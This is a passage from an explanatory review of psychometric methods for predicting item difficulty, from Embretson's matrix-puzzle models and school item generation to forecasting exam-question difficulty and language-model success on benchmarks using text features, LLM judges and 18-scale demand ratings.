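With a large slope, the chance of success rises steeply with ability, so the item separates strong solvers from weak ones well. With a slope near zero, everyone has about the same chance. Ordinarily a researcher estimates a and b separately for each item. In Embretson's version, both are weighted sums of the item's features. From responses to 90 generated puzzles, three for each structure, the weights came out as

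b = −2.142 + 0.715 × rules + 0.784 × abstraction − 0.748 × fusion − 0.373 × distortion

a = 1.379 − 0.034 × rules − 0.033 × abstraction − 0.384 × fusion − 0.325 × distortion − 0.504 × overlay

A puzzle with three rules and overlaid objects, but no abstraction, fusion or distortion, has a difficulty of −2.142 + 3 × 0.715 = 0.003 and a slope of 1.379 − 3 × 0.034 − 0.504 = 0.773. A solver of ability 1 has log-odds of 0.773 × (1 − 0.003) = 0.77, which is a 68% chance of success. The table compares this puzzle with three others.

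| Puzzle | Difficulty | Slope | Chance at ability −1 | Chance at ability 0 | Chance at ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rules, separate objects | 0.003 | 1.277 | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| Three rules, overlaid objects | 0.003 | 0.773 | 32% | 50% | 68% |
| Four rules, overlaid objects | 0.718 | 0.739 | 22% | 37% | 55% |
| Three rules, fused objects | −0.745 | 0.893 | 44% | 66% | 83% |

Overlaying the objects leaves the difficulty unchanged but narrows the gap between weak and strong solvers from 56 percentage points to 36, so a designer who wants puzzles that measure reasoning would avoid overlaying. Fusion makes the puzzle easier by about as much as removing a rule does, which is surprising because fusion should make the figures harder to perceive.

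Embretson compared this model with simpler and more complex ones. One treats all puzzles as alike, and another gives each puzzle its own difficulty and slope. The last column below shows how much each model improves on the first, as a share of the second's improvement.

| Model | Parameters | Deviance | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All puzzles alike | 2 | 31,382 | 0% |
| Features set difficulty (LLTM) | 7 | 28,768 | 44% |
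| Features set difficulty and slope | 12 | 28,523 | 48% |
| Each structure has its own values | 60 | 26,152 | 88% |
| Each puzzle has its own values | 180 | 25,406 | 100% |

These shares describe the fit to individual responses, so they are not comparable with the 79% of variance in difficulty. Knowing which of the 30 structures a puzzle came from gives most of the possible improvement in fit, so puzzles with the same structure draw similar responses. The five features give only about half of the possible improvement, so the theory misses some of the differences between structures. The features' weights were also fitted to the same 90 puzzles. When Embretson wrote the chapter, nobody had yet run a test that generated matrix puzzles during the session and relied on predicted difficulty alone.

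### Whether the effects add up

Carpenter, Just and Shell's theory implies that a solver who misses any one rule can't complete the puzzle. The chance of success should then be the product of the chances of handling each part, whereas the LLTM adds the difficulties of the parts. *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* (Preuß and Preckel, 2025) compared the two assumptions on four-by-four puzzles that Preckel had built from five kinds of rule and four design principles. The participants came mainly from schools and clubs for the intellectually gifted. The additive model's difficulties correlated at 0.91 with the fitted difficulties, compared with 0.70 for the multiplicative model's. Adding interactions between rules and design principles to a regression didn't noticeably improve it.

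One explanation they offer is that the puzzles are multiple-choice. A solver who has found only one of two rules can still answer correctly by eliminating the options that break it and guessing among the rest. An agent repairing a code library has no list of answers to choose from, and it will usually fail if it misses one of two necessary changes. The result for puzzles may therefore not carry over to agentic tasks.

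The weights that Preuß and Preckel estimated from the paper version also predicted difficulties in a separate online sample, with a correlation of 0.89. That sample solved the same 18 puzzles, so the weights were not tested on new ones. With only 18 puzzles, nine features made of random numbers would explain 53% of the variance on average. The usual correction for the number of features lowers the variance explained from 83% to about 63%, or a correlation of 0.80.

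Overlap and fusion, which Preckel counted as one design principle, contributed more to the difficulty of Preckel's puzzles than any other feature. In Embretson's puzzles, overlay had no effect on difficulty and fusion lowered it. The two sets of puzzles had different grids, rules and test-takers, any of which could explain the difference. Anyone who applied Embretson's weights to Preckel's puzzles would have wrongly predicted that fusion made them easier.

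### Planned difficulty in Luxembourg's schools

School mathematics is broader and less artificial than matrix puzzles, which psychologists have studied for decades, and it has less theory behind it. *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation* (Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) tested item generation in Luxembourg's national school assessment, which 35,058 pupils in grades 1, 3 and 5 took in 2021 and 2022. Only about a third of the pupils spoke Luxembourgish or German at home, so the items use pictures and very little text.

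Teachers and psychologists wrote 48 templates, half on numbers and half on shapes, and a program generated 612 items from them. The writers chose the radicals from research on how children learn mathematics or, where there was little research, from classroom experience. In one template, first-graders put pictured objects in order of size. The radicals are the starting arrangement and whether the order is small to large or large to small. Large to small should be harder because children associate larger objects with larger numbers. The incidental is the picture, which may show a familiar scene or plain shapes. The items were divided into booklets, and between 365 and 818 pupils completed each one.

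For each template, Sonnleitner and colleagues started with a model in which every item had its own difficulty. They then tried giving all items with the same radicals a shared difficulty. If this made the fit significantly worse, they took account of the picture as well, and then looked for features they had overlooked. Items that still didn't fit kept their own difficulty. The table shows the share of items that did not need their own difficulty.

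| Grade | Number items | Share explained | Shape items | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | 81% | 120 | 53% |
| 3 | 114 | 70% | 78 | 51% |
| 5 | 90 | 91% | 54 | 59% |

Sonnleitner and colleagues report averages over templates of 82% for numbers and 65% for shapes. Counting items instead gives 80% and 54%, because some of the templates that failed had produced many items. One first-grade shape template produced 48 items, and no two of them could share a difficulty. The shape templates that did worst in each grade all tested the skill of analysing and representing geometric shapes.

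These percentages, which are not shares of variance, overstate how well the radicals alone would have forecast difficulty, because they include items that fitted only after the researchers accounted for the picture or a newly discovered feature. The test also misses moderate differences. If 50% of one group of 500 pupils solved an item and 55% of another group of 500 solved a second item, the difference would not be significant. Sonnleitner and colleagues say the next step is to confirm the effects on newly generated items.

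The direction of sorting and the range of numbers affected difficulty in grade 1, and carrying a digit in addition did so in grade 3, but none of these radicals had a significant effect in grade 5. The researchers attribute this to practice. A feature's weight therefore depends on who is solving the items, and weights that a forecaster estimates from older AI agents may not hold for newer ones.

### The cover story and the pupils it affected

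The pictures changed the difficulty in six of the seven number templates in grade 1, seven of eight in grade 3 and two of eight in grade 5, although they were supposed to be incidental. For shapes, the share fell from half of the templates in grade 1 to a quarter in grade 5. Older children seem to be better at seeing the same problem behind different pictures. Usually one particular picture made the items harder or easier, and in a few templates the difference was between a real-life scene and an abstract version. Sonnleitner and colleagues found no pattern that would help a forecaster predict which pictures matter.

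They also checked whether a feature affected some groups of pupils differently from others. In one first-grade template, children add dots to mushrooms until they reach a given total. Girls found this easier than boys when the total was 10, but not when it was 5. Earlier research suggests this is because girls more often count while boys more often recall the answer, and counting is slower but more reliable. Green and Smith raised this problem with the LLTM, whose single set of weights can't describe solvers who use different methods. Gender changed the effect of a radical in 11 of the 24 number templates and 12 of the 24 shape templates. Interest in mathematics did so in 12 number templates and 10 shape templates.

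Such differences can be a legitimate part of what a mathematics test measures, but differences that come from the picture are harder to defend. The choice of picture most often affected pupils with a migration background, in eight templates in each subject. Home language mattered much less, so the cause is probably familiarity with the scenes rather than vocabulary. Gender also changed the effect of the picture in some shape templates. The researchers tested many combinations of features and groups at the 5% level, so some of these results are probably due to chance.

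### Why items from one template still differ

Items with the same radicals form an item family. If the incidentals had no effect at all, every item in a family would be equally hard. Geerlings and colleagues instead assume that each incidental change shifts the difficulty a little, in a direction nobody can predict. In their linear item cloning model, the difficulty of item i in family f is

b_if = d_f1 β_1 + d_f2 β_2 + … + d_fR β_R + ε_if

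Here β_r is the weight of radical r, and d_fr is the number of times the family uses it. The sum is the family's average difficulty. This is the LLTM with an error term, applied to several items with the same features. The variance of the error ε_if measures how much the incidentals affect difficulty. With several items, the designer can tell whether a prediction is wrong because of an overlooked radical, which shifts the whole family, or because of incidentals, which scatter the items around the family's average.

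Geerlings and colleagues applied the model to an analogy test taken by 1,350 children aged 6 to 14. Each item shows one figure changing into another, and the child has to apply the same change to a third. The test has 11 families of three items. The radicals were the number of changes and the number of elements in the first figure, and each additional change or element raised the difficulty by about 0.9.

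Four families had the same values on both radicals, so the model gave them the same average difficulty, −1.43. When the researchers estimated each family's average without this constraint, they got −2.12, −1.85, −1.70 and −0.91. They concluded that the two radicals were not enough to explain the families' difficulty. The test's creators had named other sources of difficulty, such as how closely the wrong answers resemble the right one, but had not varied them systematically.

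A better list of radicals could remove at most about 56% of the unexplained variance. The variance of the errors was 0.284 with only the two radicals and 0.124 when each family had its own average, so the remaining 44% comes from incidentals. The 0.124 is uncertain because each family has only three items (95% interval 0.045 to 0.227). If it is right, a child with a 50% chance on a typical item from the fourth of those families would have a 37% chance on an item one standard deviation harder. The two items have the same radicals, so a forecast based on radicals can't predict this difference.

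Geerlings and colleagues also used simulations to test how best to allocate a fixed number of test-takers. Estimates of family averages and the weights of radicals were generally more accurate with more items per family, even though fewer people answered each item. With eight families and 1,000 people, doubling the items per family from 10 to 20 reduced the average error in the weights from 0.102 to 0.086, although responses per item fell from 100 to 50.

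### What predicted difficulty costs an adaptive test

An adaptive test gives harder questions after successes and easier ones after failures. It needs a difficulty for every question, both to choose the next one and to calculate the final score. If the difficulties are predictions, their errors make the estimate of the test-taker's ability less precise, and the test has to be longer to compensate.

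Luo and Yang (2024), in *Efficiency of computerized adaptive testing with a cognitively designed item bank*, used simulation to measure how much precision a test loses when it uses predicted difficulties instead of fitted ones. They created 300 items in 30 families, with each item's true difficulty equal to a sum of three features plus a random error, and simulated 1,000 people taking an adaptive test. With fitted difficulties, the typical error in estimated ability after 30 items was about 0.354, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results with predicted difficulties. The last column gives the number of extra items needed to bring the error down to 0.4, based on a curve they fitted to their results.

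| Variance in difficulty explained | Correlation | Error after 30 items | Extra items for an error of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.77 | 0.446 | 19 |
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.418 | 11 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.392 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.367 | 2 |

A test with fitted difficulties needs about 22 items to reach an error of 0.4. If the difficulties were instead predicted from features that explained 79% of their variance, as Embretson's did on the Raven test, it would need about 28. About six extra items is a small addition if it avoids having to try out every new item. At 60%, the test would need 41 items, nearly twice as many as with fitted difficulties.

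In a simulation of the GRE by Bejar and colleagues, differences between questions from the same template made scores less precise but didn't bias them. They then gave people an experimental test that generated its questions during the session. Its scores correlated with official GRE scores about as highly as two official scores for the same person correlate with each other.

Prediction errors have so little effect here because an ability estimate combines many items, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A forecast for a single task has no other errors to cancel its own. The cancelling also requires independent errors, as in Luo and Yang's simulation, where the feature weights come from responses to the same items. If a designer reuses weights from another test and one is wrong, as Embretson's weight for fusion would have been for Preckel's puzzles, the predicted difficulty of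 every item with that feature is off in the same direction, and adding more of these items doesn't correct the score.

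## Predicting the difficulty of exam questions from their text

Embretson could calculate the difficulty of a new matrix puzzle because she had a theory of what makes such puzzles hard. No such theory exists for most exam questions. Fischer could say which operations make one calculus problem harder than another, but nobody can do this for questions about kidney disease. Researchers instead train a statistical model on several hundred questions with known difficulties, and it learns weights that relate a question's wording to its difficulty.

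The model can use a question's wording as simple counts, such as the number of words, or as an embedding. BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, turns a text into 768 numbers, and nobody knows beforehand which of them relate to difficulty. With so many features, a model can fit the questions it was trained on and still predict new ones poorly, so only its errors on held-out questions show how well it predicts.

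Most studies report these errors as a root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The baseline is to guess the average difficulty for every question, which gives an error equal to the standard deviation of the difficulties. The share of variance a model explains is one minus the squared ratio of its error to the baseline error.

### Medical licensing questions

In 2024, the National Board of Medical Examiners ran a public contest at the Building Educational Applications (BEA) workshop. It released 667 retired multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), 466 for training and 201 for testing. Each question's difficulty was based on the share of examinees who had answered it correctly.

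*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) summarises the results of the competition, in which 17 teams submitted 43 sets of predictions. The winning model had an error of 0.299 and explained less than 8% of the variance in difficulty. Always guessing the average gave an error of 0.311, which ranked 16th. Xiong and colleagues later matched the winner's error using five simple properties: the length of the question, the length of the options, the number of options, whether there was an image, and which of the exam's three stages the question came from.

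More data probably wouldn't have helped much. In 2019, Ha, Yaneva and colleagues had 12,038 questions from the same exam, and their predictions had a correlation of only 0.32 with difficulty. They attributed this to the exam's quality rules, which require writers to avoid padding, misleading details, and correct answers that are longer or more specific than the wrong ones. These rules make the exam fairer but remove most of the differences in wording that a statistical model could use.

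Fine-tuning, which continues a language model's training on examples of the task, later reduced the error slightly. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item Difficulty Modeling Using Fine-Tuned Small and Large Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT and its relative RoBERTa. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, report that the lowest error from that work was 0.2926, equivalent to explaining about 11% of the variance. Versions of BERT trained on medical text brought no significant improvement. GPT-4, a far larger model, didn't beat the small ones, and asking it to reason step by step made little difference.

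### Reading questions and the school grade

Predictions for school reading tests look much better. *Prediction of Item Difficulty for Reading Comprehension Items* (Kapoor, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used 1,076 questions on 170 passages from New York and Texas tests for grades 3 to 8. The best model had an error of 0.59, compared with 0.92 for the baseline, and its predictions correlated with the true difficulties at 0.77.

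Most of this comes from the school grade. Examiners aim each test at its own grade, so about 60% of pupils answer the average question correctly in every grade. To put all the questions on one scale, Kapoor and colleagues take the average reading ability of each grade from a separate national test and calculate

difficulty = average ability of the grade − log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of pupils who answered correctly. If 60% of third-graders solve one question and 60% of eighth-graders solve another, the first has a difficulty of −0.30 and the second 1.69. This gap of two units, more than twice the standard deviation of all the difficulties, depends only on the grade. A model that knows the grade therefore already knows much of the answer.

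The table compares predictions of this difficulty with predictions of the raw percentage correct, which barely varies between grades.

| Information used | Error (baseline 0.92) | Correlation with difficulty | Correlation with raw percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, grade and year only | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Measures of the text only | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Embeddings from the Llama model only | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
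| Everything, with compressed ModernBERT embeddings | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The state, grade and year explain 52% of the variance in difficulty without the question's text, and all the other predictors together add seven percentage points. Measures of the text partly reveal the grade, because New York prescribes a range of readability scores for the passages in each band of grades. Used alone, these measures have a correlation of 0.75 with difficulty, which falls to 0.11 once the effect of grade is removed from the target. The embeddings still have a correlation of 0.35 at best, about the same as Ha and colleagues found for medical questions. An examiner comparing two fifth-grade questions should therefore expect a correlation closer to 0.35 than to the 0.77 achieved with all the predictors.

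### Which features help

*Text-Based Approaches to Item Difficulty Modeling in Large-Scale Assessments* (Peters, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 studies that predicted difficulties measured on real test-takers. Seventeen of them report an ordinary correlation between predicted and measured difficulty, which ranges from 0.04 to 0.87 with a median of 0.55. The review uses each study's best result, so a typical attempt does worse.

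A correlation of 0.55 explains 30% of the variance, so the typical error is about a sixth smaller than with no features. Human experts aren't clearly better. In one comparison that Peters and colleagues cite, the correlation between experts' judgements and fitted difficulty was only 0.38.

The features that predict difficulty vary by subject. Vocabulary, sentence structure and readability predict it well in language tests, where language is part of what the test measures. In mathematics and medicine, the topic or skill matters more. Models generally did better when given the correct answer and the wrong options as well as the question. For reading comprehension, an earlier review linked difficulty to how abstract the passage is and how plausible the wrong options are.

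Hand-made features, like those of the linear logistic test model, still compete with embeddings, especially when there are few questions to learn from. In the BEA contest, Fulari and Rusert got an error of 0.302 with a small set of linguistic features. With BERT's 768-number embeddings, their error was 0.614, about twice that of guessing the average. Another entrant, *UnibucLLM* (2024), found that a simple model trained on fixed embeddings did better on new questions than a fine-tuned language model. Peters and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 1,000 training questions.

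The 0.87 at the top of the range comes from *Estimating Item Difficulty Using Large Language Models and Tree-Based Machine Learning Algorithms* (Razavi and Powers, 2025). Razavi and Powers had GPT-4o answer 20 fixed questions about each mathematics item and 13 about each reading item, such as whether it takes several steps and how tempting the wrong options are. They then trained a second model to predict difficulty from those answers, which worked better than asking GPT-4o for a difficulty rating directly. But their 5,170 items run from kindergarten to grade 5, and the average difficulty in mathematics rises from −3.49 to 0.02 over those years, so differences between grades probably inflate this correlation too.

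### Asking a language model for a rating

A large language model can rate a question's difficulty without any training examples. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) tested ten models by having them rate 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, on a scale from 1 to 10. Even with the best of up to eight prompts for each model, the errors ranged from 1.40 to 2.25, worse than the 1.19 from always guessing the average. The rank correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37.

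All ten models rated the questions as easier than they were, OpenAI's o3 by about three points. Adding a constant to every rating corrects this but doesn't change the order of the questions. Some of the error may come from the set-up, because the models read written descriptions instead of diagrams and tables, and Brant and colleagues left minor mistakes in those descriptions.

More capable models can be worse at predicting difficulty. Wang and colleagues had several GPT models label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. Of the 65 hard questions in the test set, GPT-4.1 in its best setting labelled 28 as hard, and the newer GPT-5.4 labelled three as hard. GPT-5 labelled none as hard and 37 as easy. Longer reasoning made GPT-5's labels worse. Its agreement score, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect labels, fell from 0.41 with minimal reasoning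 to 0.20 with the default amount.

GPT-5 did much less badly at ordering the questions than at labeling them. At default settings, its rank correlation with the true levels was 0.46, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4.1. Its ordering partly matched the true difficulty, but its threshold for "hard" was far too high. A fine-tuned BERT variant had the best agreement score, 0.625 against 0.578 for GPT-4.1, though a test set of 217 questions is too small for that gap to be strong evidence that it is better.

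*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models on four exams. The models' difficulty ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the questions' difficulty for human test-takers. The correlation was highest, at 0.41, for mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, and lowest, at 0.13, for the medical questions from the BEA contest. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44 and GPT-5 averaged 0.34, although GPT-5 was the best model on the medical questions. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the results of human test-takers.

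### Language models as pupils

Both papers attribute these failures to a curse of knowledge, in which a model that finds a question easy misjudges what makes it hard for people. Li and colleagues found that more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for people. They also treated the 21 models as a class of students and fitted a Rasch model to their answers. The resulting difficulties had a rank correlation with the human ones of 0.13 on the medical questions and 0.39 on SAT mathematics. When almost every model solves a question, the models' answers can't be used to tell whether people find it hard.

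Telling the models to answer like weak students did little to bring back the missing errors, because they mostly kept giving the answers they knew. Their accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, and GPT-4o's score on the medical questions rose from 95.2% to 96.0%.

Role-play had more effect on ratings. Averaging each model's ratings over several roles raised the mean rank correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this to averaging out noise, since no single role helped consistently. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the role of a weak student, it got better at identifying hard questions and worse at identifying easy ones, which suggests that the role mainly raised its ratings.

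Weaker models can be more useful for predicting difficulty because they get more questions wrong. Xiong and colleagues tested 13 openly available models on the medical questions, and the most informative was Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, although some of the others were several times larger. They also recorded the probability each model gave to the correct option. This is more informative than whether the answer was right, because a correct answer given with 55% confidence indicates a harder question than one given with 99%. The best rank correlation with difficulty for humans was 0.33 using this probability and 0.27 using right or wrong answers.

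### Comparing questions in pairs

Xiong and colleagues got better results when they had a model pick the harder of two questions instead of rating each one. Unlike a rating, a comparison doesn't require information about the examinees' ability. They compared each question with at least 40 others and gave the model every pair twice, once in each order, because the order can influence its choice. If the two choices conflicted, each question got half a win.

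A Bradley–Terry model then converts the wins into difficulties. It is the Rasch formula with a second question in place of the solver, so the chance that the judge picks one question as harder depends only on the difference between their difficulties. The best judge, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, chose correctly in 67% of the pairs where its two verdicts agreed. Despite the errors, its comparisons ranked the training questions better than its direct ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.42 against 0.35. Ten to fifteen comparisons per question gave about 95% of the accuracy that 40 gave, but more comparisons didn't make up for a poor judge.

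On the 201 test questions, predictions combining the comparisons, the models' own answers and the five simple properties had a rank correlation of 0.447, compared with 0.25 for the contest winner. Their error fell to 0.280, and they explained about 19% of the variance. A single direct rating per question from Claude Opus 5 did about as well, at 0.443. Claude Opus 5 is a stronger model than GPT-5, which had 0.36 on the full set of 667 questions, so greater ability doesn't always make a model a worse judge of human difficulty.

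In agentic tasks the solver is a language model, so a judge needs to predict where models fail rather than imagine how a person thinks. Li and colleagues checked whether each model rated the questions it had answered wrongly as more difficult. The average AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing, even though the models could see the correct answer while rating. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 0.67.

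## Rating what a question demands of a language model

Two language models can fail the same question for different reasons. One may not know the chemistry, while the other knows it but gets the arithmetic wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each question 18 ratings instead of one difficulty, and scores each model on 18 matching abilities. The questions are ordinary benchmark questions with a single answer. The model reads one prompt and writes one reply, without tools or further steps, so none of the questions is an agentic task.

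### Eighteen scales and their levels

Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The last two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or online, where a model could have memorised it. Volume reflects how long a fully competent person would need to answer. Ten simple additions that must all be right have a higher volume than a single addition but require the same level of quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

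The levels run from 0 to 5, where 5 means "5 or above". Zhou and colleagues base them on how rare success is among people, so that level 3 in chemistry is comparable with level 3 in logic. At level l, a group of about 10^l people should have a 95% chance of including at least one who answers correctly. For level 3 the group is 1,000 people, so about 3 people in 1,000 can solve the question (1 − 0.997^1000 is 0.95). On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 also correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. These are rules of thumb for writing the scales, and nobody measured them by giving the questions to groups of that size.

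Questions that are hard for people may be easy for models, as the medical exam questions showed. Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* that how closely difficulty for people matched difficulty for models varied with the linguistic skill tested, so a scale anchored to people may suit some fields better than others.

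GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rates each question on one scale at a time. It receives a description of the scale, three example questions for each level, and the question to rate. It reasons step by step, then gives a whole-number rating. Zhou and colleagues did this for 18 scales and 16,108 questions, which produced 289,944 ratings. The questions come from 20 benchmarks and fall into 63 groups, such as law, organic reactions and date arithmetic.

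To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions on each scale, with three people rating each question, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 against the settled human ratings. The people had averaged 0.83 among themselves before the discussion. The choice of rater matters somewhat, since DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.83 and a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.74.

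Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 questions. They dropped those that GPT-4o flagged as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered in the answer key, and later those for which two grading models gave different grades. This filtering removed noise that no forecast could predict, so forecasts would probably be less accurate on an unfiltered benchmark.

### One question on all the scales

The table lists the ratings on all 18 scales for one medical question in the collection, about a 58-year-old man. The last column gives the Rasch formula's result for each level, using an invented model with an ability of 4.3 on every scale.

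| Level | Scales | Chance at ability 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences (including medicine) | 33% |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences | 57% |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality | 79% |
| 2 | Attention and scanning, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume | 91% |
| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one does and doesn't know | 96% |
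| 0 | Abstraction, modelling other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences | 99% |

The ratings suggest where a model would fail. The question needs some arithmetic and reasoning, but a model that gets it wrong most likely lacks the medical knowledge.

### Reading a model's abilities off its successes

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's abilities by running it on the whole collection and analysing the results one scale at a time. Because few questions make only one kind of demand, they keep only the questions at each level that have no higher rating on any other scale. The medical question counts towards a model's ability in applied sciences, where its rating is highest, but not at level 4 of natural sciences, because a model could fail it for lack of medical knowledge.

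They then plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. For Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, about 3,800 questions qualify on the natural-sciences scale, and the ability is 4.3. The model should solve half of the questions at level 4.3, more but not all at level 3, and fewer at level 5.

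The average score on those questions is 62%, but it depends on how many hard questions the collection contains. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5 would lower the average to below 40%. The success rate at each level would stay the same, so the ability would remain 4.3. Adding new models to the study also leaves the ability unchanged, whereas in a Rasch analysis it could change.

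The method works less well for very strong models. Several of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, have abilities above 5, where the collection has no separate levels. Their scores are extrapolated from the curve by assuming that every model fails at level 20. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which profiles 21 models, also includes extrapolated scores.

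### Combining the profile with the ratings

Zhou and colleagues give a formula that turns an ability profile and a question's ratings into a forecast. For each scale, p_i is the Rasch chance of success, as in the last column of the table, and g is the chance of a lucky guess. The overall forecast is

S = [(p_1^r + p_2^r + … + p_18^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

With r = 1, this is the ordinary average. Smaller values of r give more weight to the lowest chances. Of the values Zhou and colleagues report, r = 0.25 best separated successes from failures, with an average AUC of 0.76.

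The formula gives the invented model a 68% chance of answering the medical question correctly, assuming that a guess never works. That looks too high, since the model has only a 33% chance on the question's hardest scale. If the question required no applied science, the forecast would rise only to 72%, because the formula averages 19 numbers and the demand the model is most likely to fail has little effect on the result. On average, the forecasts miss the observed success rates by about 11 percentage points.

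The main method is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts questions by their ratings, for example first by whether applied science is above 4 and then by whether volume is above 2. Zhou and colleagues train a separate forest for each model on the 18 ratings, the unguessability and the model's past successes and failures. The forest doesn't use the ability profile, but it can learn that one very high rating is enough to make failure likely. Its forecasts are off by about 1 percentage point on average when the new questions resemble the ones it was trained on.

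The logistic regression is closer than the forest to the linear logistic test model because it adds up weighted ratings, although it fits separate weights for each language model. Its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the forest, so a weighted sum captures most of what the ratings can predict.

### Familiar questions, new groups and new benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues compared the forest with two predictors that work directly from the question's text. One is another forest, trained on the average of the GloVe embeddings of the question's words. GloVe is an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The other predictor is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives the AUC averaged over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

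| Questions to forecast | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar groups | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Groups withheld from training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks withheld from training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar kinds of question, the ratings predict no better than fine-tuning, but they take far less computation to use once the questions have been rated. Training the forest for one model takes four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for fine-tuning. The ratings have an advantage on new benchmarks, where the embeddings do worse than guessing. For GPT-4o, the embeddings' AUC is 0.40, which means the predictor tended to rank failures above successes. It had presumably learned which words go with hard questions in the training benchmarks, and those associations reversed in the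 new ones. The embeddings come from GloVe, which dates from 2014, though, so the fine-tuned model is the more serious competitor.

Some of the 0.84 may come from telling hard benchmarks from easy ones, much as school grade inflated the correlations for reading tests. Zhou and colleagues point out that forecasting every question with the average accuracy over all questions gives an AUC of 0.5. Each group's own average would be a harder baseline to beat.

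The AUC drops more on new benchmarks for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. For OpenAI's o1, it fell from 0.85 on familiar questions to 0.71 on withheld benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. One cause is probably that the collection has too few very hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of it correctly. Today's models are even stronger, so a forecaster would need harder questions to learn where they fail.

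Much of the accuracy also comes from properties that have little to do with skill. The forest reached 0.74 on familiar questions and 0.64 on new benchmarks using only atypicality, volume and unguessability. Without those three, it reached 0.83 on familiar questions and 0.73 on new benchmarks. With only six of the 19 numbers, it reached 0.81 on familiar questions and 0.74 on new benchmarks, where the full set did only slightly better. However, Zhou and colleagues chose the six by their importance in forests trained on the same collection.

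### Predicting one difficulty from an embedding

Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, keep a single difficulty for each question and predict it from the question's embedding. The output of a trained predictor f takes the place of the fitted difficulty b. With the Rasch formula, the log-odds of success would become

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − f(x)

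where x is the embedding of the question. They call this amortised calibration, because they pay the cost of training f once and spread it over every question that comes later. A new question needs an embedding, but no model has to answer it first.

In a study of 172 language models on 22 datasets, using an item response model roughly halved the number of questions needed to measure a model's ability reliably. Predicted difficulties worked about as well as difficulties estimated from models' answers, and cost much less to obtain. The researchers also fine-tuned a language model to write new questions at a requested difficulty, which is item generation without a list of radicals (the features that determine an item's difficulty).

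As in adaptive testing, errors in the difficulties do less harm to ability estimates than to a forecast for a single question. The approach also assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for every model. Models with different abilities have different chances of success on a question, but a question with a higher f(x) is harder for all of them.

To compare a single rating with the full set, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained the forest on that rating alone. The AUC was 0.73 on familiar questions, compared with 0.84 for the full set. It was about 0.70 on both withheld groups and withheld benchmarks, compared with 0.81 and 0.75 for the full set. The full set's advantage therefore shrinks from 0.11 on familiar questions to about 0.05 on new benchmarks, the case that matters most to a designer with no results. Part of this advantage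 comes from unguessability, which the single rating doesn't include.

### Questions that are hard for one model and easy for another

A single rating could have a low AUC just because the rating is poor. Results from many models allow a more direct test of whether one difficulty per question is enough. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. OpenBuddy and Smaug differ by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy is better at ordering adjectives and Smaug at logical puzzles about three objects.

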